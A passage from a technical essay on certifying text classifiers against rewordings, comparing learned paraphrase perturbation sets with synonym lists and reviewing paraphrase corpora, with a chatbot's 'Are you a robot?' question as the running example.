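The factor H is needed because training controls the decoder's error at codes from the encoder, while random members of the set are decoded from codes drawn from the prior. To extend the bound to the prior, Wong and Kolter bound the ratio of the two densities. Far from the centre, that ratio can grow exponentially, without limit, so the proof works only for a truncated prior. Even then, H is a product of one ratio per dimension, and each ratio grows exponentially with Kᵢ and r.

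With the CIFAR10 figures from the estimate above, the factor for a single dimension exceeds 10¹⁵⁰, and there are about 500 such factors. The theorem shows that better training eventually lowers the average error, but it gives no useful numerical guarantee. The useful evidence is again the measured expected approximation error of 0.029.

Wong and Kolter consider some gap between the two bounds desirable. If a random member had to be almost as close to x̃ as the best member, the set could contain little variety. For the moved and rotated digits, the expected error is about five times the approximation error, because a digit tilted left is far from the same digit tilted right. A high expected error can therefore mean either that the set is varied or that many of its members are not plausible perturbations, and the error alone is not enough to tell which.

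### Does sufficient likelihood keep nonsense out?

Locus Lab's blog post on the method presents the two properties as opposing limits. It points out that a set containing every possible image would satisfy the necessary subset property with zero error, so another condition has to limit how much the set contains. According to the post, sufficient likelihood does this, because a set that gives real variants high likelihood in expectation cannot contain "too much".

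That claim is too strong. Suppose we add a latent coordinate to a good generator, so that it produces good variants when the coordinate is positive and static when it is negative. Half of all random members are then nonsense. The likelihood of each real variant falls by at most a factor of two, because the generator works as before half the time. The approximation error does not change, since the closest member is still in the set.

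A factor of two in likelihood matters little in high dimensions. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, so with a Gaussian decoder, lowering the mean squared error of the good members by 0.00045 would offset it. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give a more extreme version of the argument. A good model altered to emit noise 99% of the time loses at most log 100, or 4.61, in log-likelihood, while different CIFAR10 models can differ by thousands. They conclude that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent.

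The same is true of text. Perplexity, the usual score for a language model, is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives each word. If a generator has a perplexity of 20 on ten-word rewordings and half of its output becomes gibberish, the perplexity rises only to about 21.4. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out more generally that perplexity captures diversity but penalises occasional bad samples too little.

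Training doesn't reliably remove the nonsense either. The objective evaluates the decoder only at codes the encoder produces for real variants. If those codes all fall on the good side of the switch, the KL divergence is somewhat higher, but the decoder receives no training signal about its output on the other side.

The expected approximation error is more sensitive than the likelihood it stands in for. If the static has a mean squared error of 0.2 and makes up half of the set, the expected error rises from 0.029 to about 0.11, which a developer would notice. If it makes up only 1% of the set, the expected error is 0.031, which looks like an ordinary difference between two training runs. That 1% is probably harmless when the set is used to augment training data, but an attacker who picks the worst member can choose from it every time.

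### The furthest member of the set

Wong and Kolter also report what they call the overapproximation error, the largest error anywhere in the set:

max ‖ x̃ − g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) ‖² over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε.

For CIFAR10, a 50-step attack found an error of 0.17, compared with 0.029 for random members of the set. The 0.17 figure is a lower bound on the true maximum, because the attack may have missed a larger error.

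They explain that CVAE training does not guarantee a low overapproximation error, and they illustrate the problem with a function of a single latent number. For a > 0, let

- δₐ(z) = a³z + a for −1/a² ≤ z < 0
- δₐ(z) = −a³z + a for 0 ≤ z < 1/a²
- δₐ(z) = 0 everywhere else.

This is a triangular spike at zero with height a and total width 2/a². Its area is 1/a, so its average under a standard Gaussian is less than 1/a. As a grows, the average error goes to zero while the maximum goes to infinity.

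With a = 1,000, the average is below 0.0004 and the peak is 1,000. Fewer than one random code in a million lands on the spike. A gradient search would probably miss it too, because the function is flat everywhere else. The spike has a slope of a billion, which is unlikely in a trained decoder, but no bound on the decoder's average error rules it out.

Wong and Kolter also argue that a low overapproximation error isn't always desirable. The exact set of rotated and shifted digits has a high error even though every member is correct, so reducing the error would remove real variation.

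Distance from one observed variant is a poor test of whether an output is legitimate. "Am I speaking with a person?" shares almost no words with "Are you a robot?", but the chatbot's classifier should treat them alike. "Are you a nice robot?" adds only one word to "Are you a robot?", but Gros and colleagues label it ambiguous. A test that counts changed words would reject the paraphrase and accept the ambiguous question.

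### Validity, the missing condition

Validity is the requirement that every member of S(x) is a true variant of x and keeps its label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use a labelling oracle O to make the idea of a true label precise. The oracle, in practice a group of people, gives an input its correct label or marks it as impossible to label. In these terms, validity requires at least that

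O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in S(x).

If T(x) is the set of all true variants of x, the learned set S(x) is valid when it lies inside T(x) and has full coverage when it contains T(x). Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because the set {x} is valid and the set of all inputs has full coverage. The necessary subset property tests coverage at the observed variants.

Researchers who evaluate generative models call these two requirements precision and recall. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) defines precision as the probability that a generated sample falls within the range of real data, and recall as the probability that a real sample falls within the range of generated data. But validity must hold for every member of a set, and precision is only an average, so a set with 99.9% precision can still contain an invalid member for every input.

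An output can also keep the original's label and still be a poor variant, as with a photograph of a different frog. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) has people judge separately whether a generated input is valid and then whether it keeps the label of its source. Automated validators save effort, but the study treats them only as a proxy for human judgement.

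Label preservation can vary widely, even within one generator family. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) examined valid generated images that a classifier had misclassified. With diffusion models, which build images by removing noise step by step, more than 86% of these images kept their label when the source was a pizza, but nearly half lost it when the source was a teddy bear. Because these percentages cover only misclassified images, they may differ from the percentages for random samples. They are still relevant to certification, since an attack on a perturbation set also selects images that the classifier misclassifies.

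Some later work treats the theorems as if they covered validity. Wu and colleagues write that the two properties guarantee that members of a learned set are realistic approximations of the true change, but their formal statement covers only coverage, meaning that a nearby code exists for each real variant. Robey's dissertation repeats the passage. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* includes a benchmark from the same line of work, in which verifiers must prove that a classifier is correct on all the sheared digits the generator can produce from a latent ball. This task is right only if every generated image still shows the original digit.

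Wu and colleagues are more careful when they discuss limitations. They accept that the assumptions behind the theorems may fail in practice, and propose that people validate a generator's learned changes and any counterexamples. Wong and Kolter show random and attacked images and judge most reasonable by eye. For paraphrases, people can check whether a sample of the set's members keeps the meaning and label.

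### Why pairs alone do not teach validity

Every pair (x, x̃) is a positive example, so the generator is shown what belongs in S(x) but never what to leave out. A theory of language generation suggests that this is a serious handicap. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a learner that sees random strings from an unknown language K, which is one of a known, possibly infinite, list of candidates. They call the learner consistent if, with enough data, it produces only new strings from K, and say that it has breadth if it can produce all of them. Consistency corresponds to validity, and breadth to coverage.

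They prove that for most lists of candidates, a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time, cannot achieve both consistency and breadth from positive examples alone. If the learner also sees strings labelled as outside K, both are possible for any countable list. Without such examples, consistency is still achievable if breadth is given up. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes how the known algorithm keeps switching to more restrictive languages and may end up generating only a very narrow part of K.

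The results concern exact agreement with an infinite language as the data grow without limit, so they don't prove that a paraphrase generator must fail. But they are a reason to collect sentences that look like rewordings and aren't. The negative messages in the chatbot dataset, such as "do you like robots?", are natural candidates.

### What each failure costs

A certificate for a set with low coverage doesn't apply to the real variants the set leaves out. If the chatbot's set omits "Aren't you a chatbot?", a classifier can be certified for "Are you a robot?" and still misclassify the omitted question. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) describes a similar limit for control systems, where the verified properties are guaranteed only for images the generator can produce. To measure how much the generator leaves out, the researchers use a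 network verifier to compute the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one.

Approximate coverage also doesn't guarantee robustness to the observed variants themselves. Locus Lab argues that the worst loss over the learned set is an upper bound on the worst loss over the observed variants. That follows if the set contains those variants exactly. If it contains only an image near x̃, the certificate covers that image and not x̃. On CIFAR10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 corresponds to an ℓ₂ distance of about 3.9. Much smaller changes can fool an ordinary classifier, so extending the guarantee to x̃ would require showing that the classifier's answer doesn't change over that distance.

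Invalid members cause a different problem, which depends on what is wrong with them. If S(x) contains static or a picture of another frog, the classifier has to answer "frog" on that input too. That answer does no harm, but the classifier may fail certification because of an input that doesn't belong in the set. If S(x) contains an input whose true label has changed, like Vicuna's failed rewording of a chatbot question, a certificate at x proves that the classifier gets that input wrong, and adversarial training over the set trains it to make that mistake.

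Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with ordinary norm balls on handwritten digits. They took a model proven to be at least 87% accurate when every pixel may change by up to 0.4. They then used an algorithm to try to turn each of 100 test digits into a different digit within that limit, and 40 people labelled the results. The model gave the original label to 96% of the altered images, but its labels matched the people's on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, they matched on 12%. The proof was correct, but the ball contained images that people read as other digits.

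Models trained for robustness did worse than an undefended model on images that people labelled differently after perturbation. With perturbations limited to 0.3, the undefended model agreed with people on 33% of these images. A model adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none, because training had made it ignore changes that altered the label people gave.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a perfect distance is as hard as solving the classification task. A perfect distance would always place inputs with the same true label as x closer to x than inputs with a different one. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest known example, would then make no mistakes. A perturbation set doesn't have to meet this standard, because it can be valid without containing every input that shares x's label.

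Changing the radius cannot fix both kinds of failure, because a larger ball can only improve coverage and worsen validity. A developer who picks the radius from coverage alone, as under the maximum rule, has no measurement showing when the ball is too large.

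## Choosing between a synonym list and a learned paraphrase set

For text, the usual alternative to a learned perturbation set is a list of permitted synonyms for each word, which avoids the need to choose a radius. The perturbation set is then every sentence that can be built from the lists. Certifying over this set is much easier than over a learned one, but every sentence in it has the same length and word order as the original.

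### Building a synonym set

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) built synonym lists to attack classifiers in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, and later work on certification adapted these lists. The researchers started from GloVe, a set of English word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" can therefore be close, so the researchers adjusted the vectors by counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. The candidates for a word are its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5. A language model ranks them in context, and the attack keeps the best four. The attack never changes articles or prepositions. A genetic algorithm combines substitutions until the classifier makes a mistake, altering at most 20% of the words in a movie review. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews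 that the classifier had labelled correctly.

In this attack, each substitution affects which ones are allowed next, and the same word can change repeatedly, so the meaning may drift. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, needed a set that was fixed in advance. They compute all the options from the original sentence. For position i, Sᵢ(x) contains the original word and those of its neighbours that do not make the surrounding text much less probable under a language model. For a sentence of L words, the perturbation set is

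S(x) = S₁(x) × S₂(x) × … × S_L(x),

that is, every sentence with one choice from each position. Any number of words may change at once.

### Certifying without enumeration

If a text has ten replaceable words and the synonym list gives eight options for each, including the original word, the text has 8¹⁰ possible versions, or about 1.07 billion. For the movie reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median number of possible versions is 10³¹.

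The size of the set doesn't matter for a very simple classifier, such as one that adds up a score for each word and calls the text positive if the total is above zero. The choice at one position never restricts the choice at another, so we can find the exact worst sentence by picking the lowest-scoring option at each position, which takes 80 look-ups.

A neural network mixes the words, so the worst choice at one position may depend on the others. Interval bound propagation (IBP) still handles each position separately, at the cost of an approximate answer. If φ(w)ⱼ is coordinate j of the vector for word w, IBP first computes

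ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in Sᵢ(x).

These limits define a box around the word vectors at position i. IBP then computes an interval for each value in the next layer, and so on to the output. For a weighted sum, the upper limit combines the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. If two inputs lie in [0, 1] and [2, 3] and have weights 2 and −1, the sum lies between −3 and 0. If the output interval is entirely on the correct side of the decision threshold, the classifier labels every sentence in the set correctly. The computation grows with the length of the sentence rather than the number of word combinations.

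The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. If "robot" had the vector (1, 0) and "machine" had (0, 1), the box would include (1, 1) and (0, 0). The two coordinates add up to 1 for both words, but IBP would allow any sum from 0 to 2. IBP may therefore fail to certify a correct classifier, though it never certifies an incorrect one.

Jia and colleagues reduce this slack by training the network to lower IBP's upper bound on the worst-case loss. IBP certified their best network, a small convolutional one, on 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. The network stayed correct on 75.0% under the genetic attack, so its true accuracy on worst-case substitutions lies between those figures. With ordinary training, 0.1% of reviews were certified and 7.9% stayed correct under attack. Adding random substitutions to the training data raised these figures only to 0.3% and 35.2%. Robust training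 lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

### Synonym certification since 2019

Interval bound propagation (IBP) does not work well for deep models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no IBP result for BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use. The paper's method, which does not use intervals, certified 76.45% of movie reviews. SAFER, which takes a vote over random synonym substitutions, also avoids intervals but can lose a lot of accuracy on unmodified text.

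Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how fast a network's output can change. Their bound on the change in one output is

Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

where δ is the change in the word vectors, M bounds the first derivatives and T the second. Training penalises both. The predecessor, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), used only M. The set is still eight neighbours per word at a fixed sentence length, and the networks are small.

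Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on a dataset of Yahoo questions, but this is accuracy under an attack, which does not prove that the network is robust. The figure also covers only the 63.3% of questions that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered, so it corresponds to about 57% of all questions.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to a much larger model, ChatGPT-3.5. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. CluCERT then hides words at random, fills the gaps with synonyms, keeps the largest cluster of variants with similar meanings, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. The radius, measured in words, averaged 1.58 for sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for mathematics problems.

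Each of these radii is the number of words in the shortened input that the adversary may replace with any words, not only synonyms. For "Are you a robot?", a radius of 1 would cover "Are you a doctor?", which has a different label, so a correct classifier can't have that radius.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the original and altered inputs produce the same variants when all the words the adversary altered are hidden. This holds if each hidden word becomes a blank, but it can fail if each becomes a synonym, because a synonym depends on the word it replaces. For example, "robot" might become "machine", while "doctor" might become "physician".

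A second difficulty is that Wang and colleagues replace γ, the largest probability that the answer changes when an altered word remains visible, with the winning label's vote share. They assume that the two events are roughly independent. With two labels, three of ten words visible and one word changed by the adversary, the winning share must exceed 0.8 if γ is 1, but only 0.71 under their assumption. Because the reported radii depend on this assumption, they are better treated as estimates than as certificates.

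### Rewordings of "Are you a robot?"

*TextAttack* (2020), a software library of text attacks, includes a version of Alzantot and colleagues' method that never changes very common words. In "Are you a robot?", it could change only "robot". If the neighbours of "robot" were "machine", "android" and "automaton", the set would contain "Are you a machine?" but also "Are you a android?", because "a" could not change to "an".

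A synonym list may contain no substitutes for a word. Jia and colleagues found that 24,389 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary have no neighbours. If no word in a question has a neighbour, its perturbation set contains only the question itself, and a certificate shows only that the model answers the original question correctly.

Most of the ways people ask the question lie outside the set:

- "Is this a machine?" has the right length, but "this" is not a synonym of "you".
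- "Am I speaking with a person?" has two extra words and asks about the opposite possibility.
- "Are you flesh and blood?" is an idiom, and its meaning does not come from synonyms of the original words.

Longer synonym lists would not help much. Allowing "is" for "are" and "this" for "you" would add "Is this a machine?", but because each word is chosen independently, it would also add "Is you a robot?" and "Are this a machine?" A developer could instead write out several forms of the question and attach synonyms to each. Gros and colleagues' grammar did something similar with whole phrases and still missed more than half of the positive messages.

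The rewordings that a synonym list misses may also be harder for a classifier. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) found that paraphrasing whole sentences reduced its text classifier's accuracy more than replacing words with synonyms did.

### Do the substitutions keep the meaning?

People who design synonym attacks have usually reported that their substitutions mostly leave human labels unchanged. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, 20 volunteers gave altered reviews the original label 92.3% of the time. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced an attack called TextFooler, found 92% agreement between labels for original and altered movie-review sentences, and 85% on a task that involves judging whether one sentence implies another.

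Later studies were less favourable. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one example, a "romantic ride" became a "sappy motorbike". Stricter similarity thresholds and a grammar check raised the ratings to about 4 but cut TextFooler's success rate on movie reviews from 85.0% to 13.9%. Much of these classifiers' apparent weakness therefore came from substitutions that a careful list would exclude.

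Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of original texts and 71.9% of altered ones. The attack closest to the certified lists was Jia and colleagues' faster version of the genetic attack. Participants correctly labelled 84.2% of the texts it altered, which is more than for most of the attacks and not significantly different from the originals. They rated how well it preserved meaning at 2.67 out of 4 on average, so a text can keep its label even if its meaning changes somewhat.

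All these texts were successful attacks, so the error rates may not apply to randomly chosen members of a synonym set. The study also let the genetic attack change at most 20% of the words, whereas Jia and colleagues' certified set includes sentences in which every word with a neighbour has changed. Those sentences are probably less faithful, though nobody in these studies rated them.

Errors often occur because a word has several senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of "recommend", which can mean "commend" or "urge", though only "commend" fits a favourable film review. They examined 26,600 substitutions by an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. Only 20.2% matched the sense in the original sentence, and 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours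 in the counter-fitted vectors, they found on average 0.22 synonyms with the right sense. This test is strict because it counts only WordNet's synonyms and involves no human raters. The nearest 30 neighbours will also include more distant words than the nearest eight. *AdvExpander* (2020) used human raters and found similar errors in TextFooler's output, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

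### How the two kinds of set compare

| | Synonym list | Learned paraphrase set |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A person can read every option for each word | A person can read only a sample of outputs |
| Membership | One look-up per word gives the answer | Requires a search over latent codes, and a failed search proves nothing |
| Coverage | Only rewordings with the same length and word order | Can include changes of structure, if the training pairs do |
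| Validity | One can find and delete a bad entry | A bad output has no single entry to delete |
| Cost | No paired data; milliseconds per certificate on a small network | Paired data, a trained generator and many samples per certificate |
| Proof | Covers every member, for small networks | Usually a statistical bound within a latent radius |

A synonym list is easier to inspect than a learned set, but by less than it seems. A reviewer can check 80 entries but not the billion sentences they produce, and some errors, such as "a android", appear only in combination. The list has a clearer advantage in checking membership. If a user's message fools the chatbot, the developer can tell at once whether the certificate was supposed to cover it. With a learned set, a search might find a code that produces the message, but if it finds none, the developer can't tell whether the message is outside the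 set or the search was too weak.

Coverage is the main reason to accept these disadvantages. Even a longer synonym list cannot produce a question with a different structure. Better paraphrase pairs and training can improve a learned set's coverage, but this isn't guaranteed, so the developer has to measure coverage on rewordings held out from training.

### Learning from attacks without naming a set

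In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) consider a third option, in which the learning algorithm receives no description of the perturbation set. It uses a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and a labelled example and either returns a variant that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that there is none. The aim is a low robust risk, the probability that a new example has at least one misclassified variant.

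In the simplest case, some classifier in the class being considered is right on every variant. The algorithm queries the oracle about each training example and updates the classifier whenever the oracle returns a mistake. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force the best such learner to make. If it is finite, the updates eventually stop, and the final classifier is right on every variant of every training example. Montasser and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, this robustness extends to new data. They also prove that if the dimension is infinite, no algorithm can achieve this for every perturbation set.

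For a modern network, the bound is too large to usefully limit the number of attacks or examples needed. A class of networks with 100 million parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 3.2 billion members. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so the dimension is at most 3.2 billion.

Assuming a perfect oracle is an even stronger assumption. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to specify the oracle's perturbation set, and that building a perfect oracle is generally intractable. They also analyse imperfect attackers, but the guarantee then covers only future attacks by the same attacker, whose behaviour must not change. For the chatbot, the attacker could be a group of staff who write rewordings to fool the classifier. Training against them could make the classifier more reliable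 on the kinds of rewordings they write, but it would not provide a certificate for "Are you a robot?" or a guarantee for users who phrase things differently.

### When to use each approach

A synonym list works best if wording varies mainly by single words, the classifier is small, and someone needs a proof that covers every member of the set. People should still review the substitutions in context. Learning from attacks suits a team that has capable attackers, can keep retraining, and doesn't need guarantees for individual inputs.

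A learned set is the better choice if users change the structure of their sentences and the developer can collect good pairs and check the generator's outputs. The chatbot's classifier needs one because people ask about the chatbot's identity in many forms. A short synonym list would still be an easy extra check, since an unusual word such as "automaton" may never appear in the training pairs.

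## Collecting paraphrase pairs to train on

The training pairs determine which changes of wording a learned set can contain. A program can corrupt any number of photographs without changing their labels. The closest equivalent for text is a hand-written grammar, but the one by Gros and colleagues missed too many real questions. Developers therefore usually take pairs from existing text, translation systems or language models, and some of those pairs will not be paraphrases.

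### What the pairs must provide

Both messages in a pair must have the same label, but their meanings can differ. For example, "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" have opposite literal answers, but the chatbot should reply to both by saying it is a machine.

A corpus should also contain several rewordings of each source. One perturbed copy of each rotated digit was nearly enough, because any digit can rotate in the same way. A rewording that suits one sentence may not suit another. For example, "flesh and blood" works in a question about being a robot, but not in most others. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) gives an idea of how many versions are needed to cover what people write. It compared a new caption for an image with other people's captions of the same image, and measured roughly what share of the new caption's words appeared in the others.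 The score was 0.66 with five captions to compare against and 0.88 with 40.

Real users mistype, swear and ask indirectly, so a corpus of clean, edited sentences misses some of the ways they write. The validation pairs should come from people who did not write the training pairs. Otherwise, a generator that has learned only one group's habits will seem to cover everyone's.

### Translating sentences and back

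Back-translation is an easy way to get millions of pairs. For *ParaNMT-50M*, Wieting and Gimpel (2017) started with over 50 million Czech sentences that had English versions, many of them film subtitles. They machine-translated each Czech sentence into English and paired the result with the existing English version. One pair is "so, what's half an hour?" and "half an hour won't kill you."

Two experts rated 100 pairs from each of five bands of an automatic similarity score. If we weight their ratings by the size of each band, about 56% of the pairs have the same meaning, 28% are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and 16% are not equivalent. Many of the worst pairs come from mismatched sentences in the original Czech-English collection.

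The translation system produced one side of every pair, so a generator trained to produce that side learns the system's patterns. *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext* (2017) identifies characteristics that distinguish machine translations from human sentences. Wieting and Gimpel found that a generator trained on their corpus corrects grammar and standardizes wording. For the chatbot, such a generator might turn "r u a bot" into "Are you a robot?" but rarely the reverse, so the perturbation set would leave out the way many users type.

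ParaNMT-50M also has only one rewording per source sentence. ParaBank, a similar corpus described in *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022), has several, because its developers constrained which words the translation system could choose. Back-translation also works better on some kinds of text than others. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) back-translated Wikipedia sentences but not Quora questions, because translation systems handled the questions poorly.

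### Pairs that share an answer, a picture or a news story

Quora, which wants a single page for each distinct question, released over 400,000 question pairs, labeled by whether the two questions have the same intent. About 149,000 of the pairs are duplicates. Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Generative Framework for Paraphrase Generation*, treated the duplicates as paraphrases and trained a generator on them. But Le, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Quora Question Pair Dataset for Question Similarity Task*, define duplicates as questions that the same answers would satisfy, a looser relation than having the same meaning.

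For the chatbot, this looseness is partly an advantage, since "You are talking to a chatbot" answers both "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" Many of the duplicates are even looser. A copy of the corpus on Hugging Face labels "If Trump were elected, would he pardon Edward Snowden?" and "What is Trump's take on Edward Snowden?" as duplicates. Le and colleagues found a question about getting a McDonald's franchise paired with the same question about another company, INOX. A generator that learns to swap names like this could turn "Are you a robot?" into "Are you a doctor?"

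To find such errors, Le and colleagues selected duplicates that both a BERT classifier and a name-comparison rule labeled as different. Crowd workers rejected 150 of 182 such pairs in the development data and 709 of 852 in a fifth of the training data. The rejected pairs make up 1% of all duplicates in the development data and about 2.6% in the training sample, counting only errors that both methods caught. The corrected corpus changes 22,460 training labels, but the tested method would flag only about 4,300 pairs. Most of the changes therefore come from a broader rule, which uses BERT's label whenever the names match and which the crowd workers did not check.

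Image captions are another source of pairs. Chen and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe the important parts of a picture and collected five captions for each of 82,783 training images. The workers weren't asked to paraphrase each other, so two captions of the same image can differ in meaning. For one image, a worker wrote "A tennis player swinging a racket at a ball" and another wrote "A man playing tennis with a crowd watching". In *Crisscrossed Captions*, Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020) had people rate the similarity of such pairs from 0 to 5. Many scored below 3, the level for sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in important information.

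A generator trained on captions learns to add and drop details. Dropping the crowd from a tennis caption may be harmless, but adding one word can change a message's label, as when "Are you a robot?" becomes "Are you a nice robot?" Gupta and colleagues also cut long captions to 15 words, which can remove a detail from one side of a pair. Stricter selection leaves far fewer pairs. In *Paraphrase Acquisition from Image Captions*, Gohsen, Potthast and colleagues (2023) looked for images that Wikipedia editors had captioned more than once, then filtered 355 million candidate pairs down to 30,237.

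Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, took 5,801 sentence pairs from news articles on the same topics. Two raters, with a third to settle disagreements, accepted 67% of the pairs as equivalent. The first two agreed 84% of the time, and attempts to make their instructions more precise mostly lowered agreement. Most accepted pairs still differ in some content, because a strict standard would have left only nearly identical sentences. The selection rules also required at least five words per sentence and three words in common. The pair "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" fails both rules, because the first question has only four words and the two share only "a".

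### Phrase tables and near misses

The Paraphrase Database (PPDB) contains pairs of words and phrases that have the same translation in another language. Gohsen and colleagues report that its English part has 7.6 million word pairs and 68.4 million phrase pairs. Matching by translation can pair words with different meanings when the foreign word has two senses. For example, Spanish "banco" could link "bank" with "bench". PPDB might list "a human being" as a paraphrase of "a person", but a generator can't learn from it how to restructure a whole question.

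PAWS is useful because many of its 108,463 pairs look like paraphrases but aren't. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same words but have different meanings. Zhang and colleagues swapped words within sentences, using a language model to keep the results natural, and added back-translations. Five raters judged each pair. In one part of the corpus, made only by swapping words, 9.6% of the pairs are paraphrases.

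The false pairs in PAWS are useful for training a filter. BERT trained on Quora's pairs classified 33% of the PAWS pairs from Quora correctly, and its accuracy rose to 85% after Zhang and colleagues added 12,000 PAWS examples to the training data. The true paraphrases in PAWS are less useful for training a generator, because the two sentences in each pair share most of their words.

### Rewordings written by language models

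Language models can reword any sentence as many times as needed. For *ParaFusion*, Jayawardena and Yapa (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for five rewordings of each of about 700,000 sentences and built a corpus of about 2 million pairs. They had first removed sentences that a moderation tool flagged as hateful, sexual or violent, so the corpus probably lacks the phrasing of abusive users.

They also paired rewordings with each other, not just with the source, and expected this to reduce the effect of noise. It can also increase the share of wrong pairs. If one of five rewordings is wrong, pairing each with the source makes one pair in five wrong. Pairing all six sentences with each other makes 15 pairs, and five of those, or a third, include the wrong rewording.

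*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to each reword multiple-choice questions, then kept the questions that a smaller model answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. This selection suits a benchmark of inconsistency, but it probably concentrates bad rewordings, because a model is more likely to answer wrongly if the question has changed. It reduced 31,610 questions to 10,274. If 2% of the original questions had a bad rewording and all of them were kept, their share would rise to about 6%. Choi also excluded questions of fewer than ten words, a group that would include "Are you a robot?", which are hard to reword without changing their meaning.

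The choice of paraphrasing model has a large effect on the pairs. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several models on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each rewording kept the meaning. Qwen3-8B's rewordings kept it 98.7% of the time but were often close to copies, with a diversity score of 0.48. DeepSeek-V3's kept it 96.4% of the time with a diversity of 0.88, though DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge. The small Qwen2.5-3B's kept it 64.7% of the time, with a diversity of 0.90. They also trained a generator to write rewordings that make a question-answering model fail. Its rewordings had a diversity of 0.93 but kept the meaning only 87.5% of the time.

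A set learned from Qwen3-8B's pairs would therefore be mostly valid but narrow. Testing it on held-out pairs from Qwen3-8B would not reveal the narrowness, because the same model wrote both the training pairs and the held-out pairs. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they still have their own styles. Using several models and keeping messages written by people for validation should help.

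### When one pair in twenty is false

A false-pair rate of 5% is realistic. After filtering out translations that shared too few words with the original, Zhang and colleagues had five people check each of 26,897 back-translated pairs. The majority rejected 1,376 of them, or 5.1%.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 validation pairs, about 500 of them false, and sets the radius to the largest code norm. The radius will be too large if even one false pair has a larger norm than every true pair. That is likely, because the latent code has to contain whatever information the source sentence lacks. If the source is "Are you a robot?", the code for the true paraphrase "Is this a machine?" only has to contain a change of wording, while the code for a false one like "What time do you close?" has to contain a whole new sentence.

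When the training data contains false pairs, the generator learns to produce unrelated sentences in the outer part of the ball, a problem that the image experiments did not have.

The developer can use a percentile, which means ignoring the pairs with the largest norms and using the largest norm that remains. This may help, depending on how many false pairs have large norms. For example, 300 of the 500 false pairs might have larger norms than any true pair, with the other 200 spread evenly among the true ones.

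| Radius | False pairs ignored | True pairs ignored | Pair that sets the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | False |
| 99th percentile | 100 | 0 | False |
| 97th percentile | 300 | 0 | True |
| 95th percentile | About 304 | About 196 | Almost certainly true |

At the 99th percentile, a false pair still determines the radius. The 97th is ideal, but the developer can't know that without checking pairs. The 95th leaves out about 2% of the true pairs, the rewordings furthest from their source, perhaps including "Are you flesh and blood?"

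None of these radii excludes near misses such as "Are you a nice robot?" Their codes are probably close to the centre, so a ball large enough to be useful will include them.

### Filtering and relabelling

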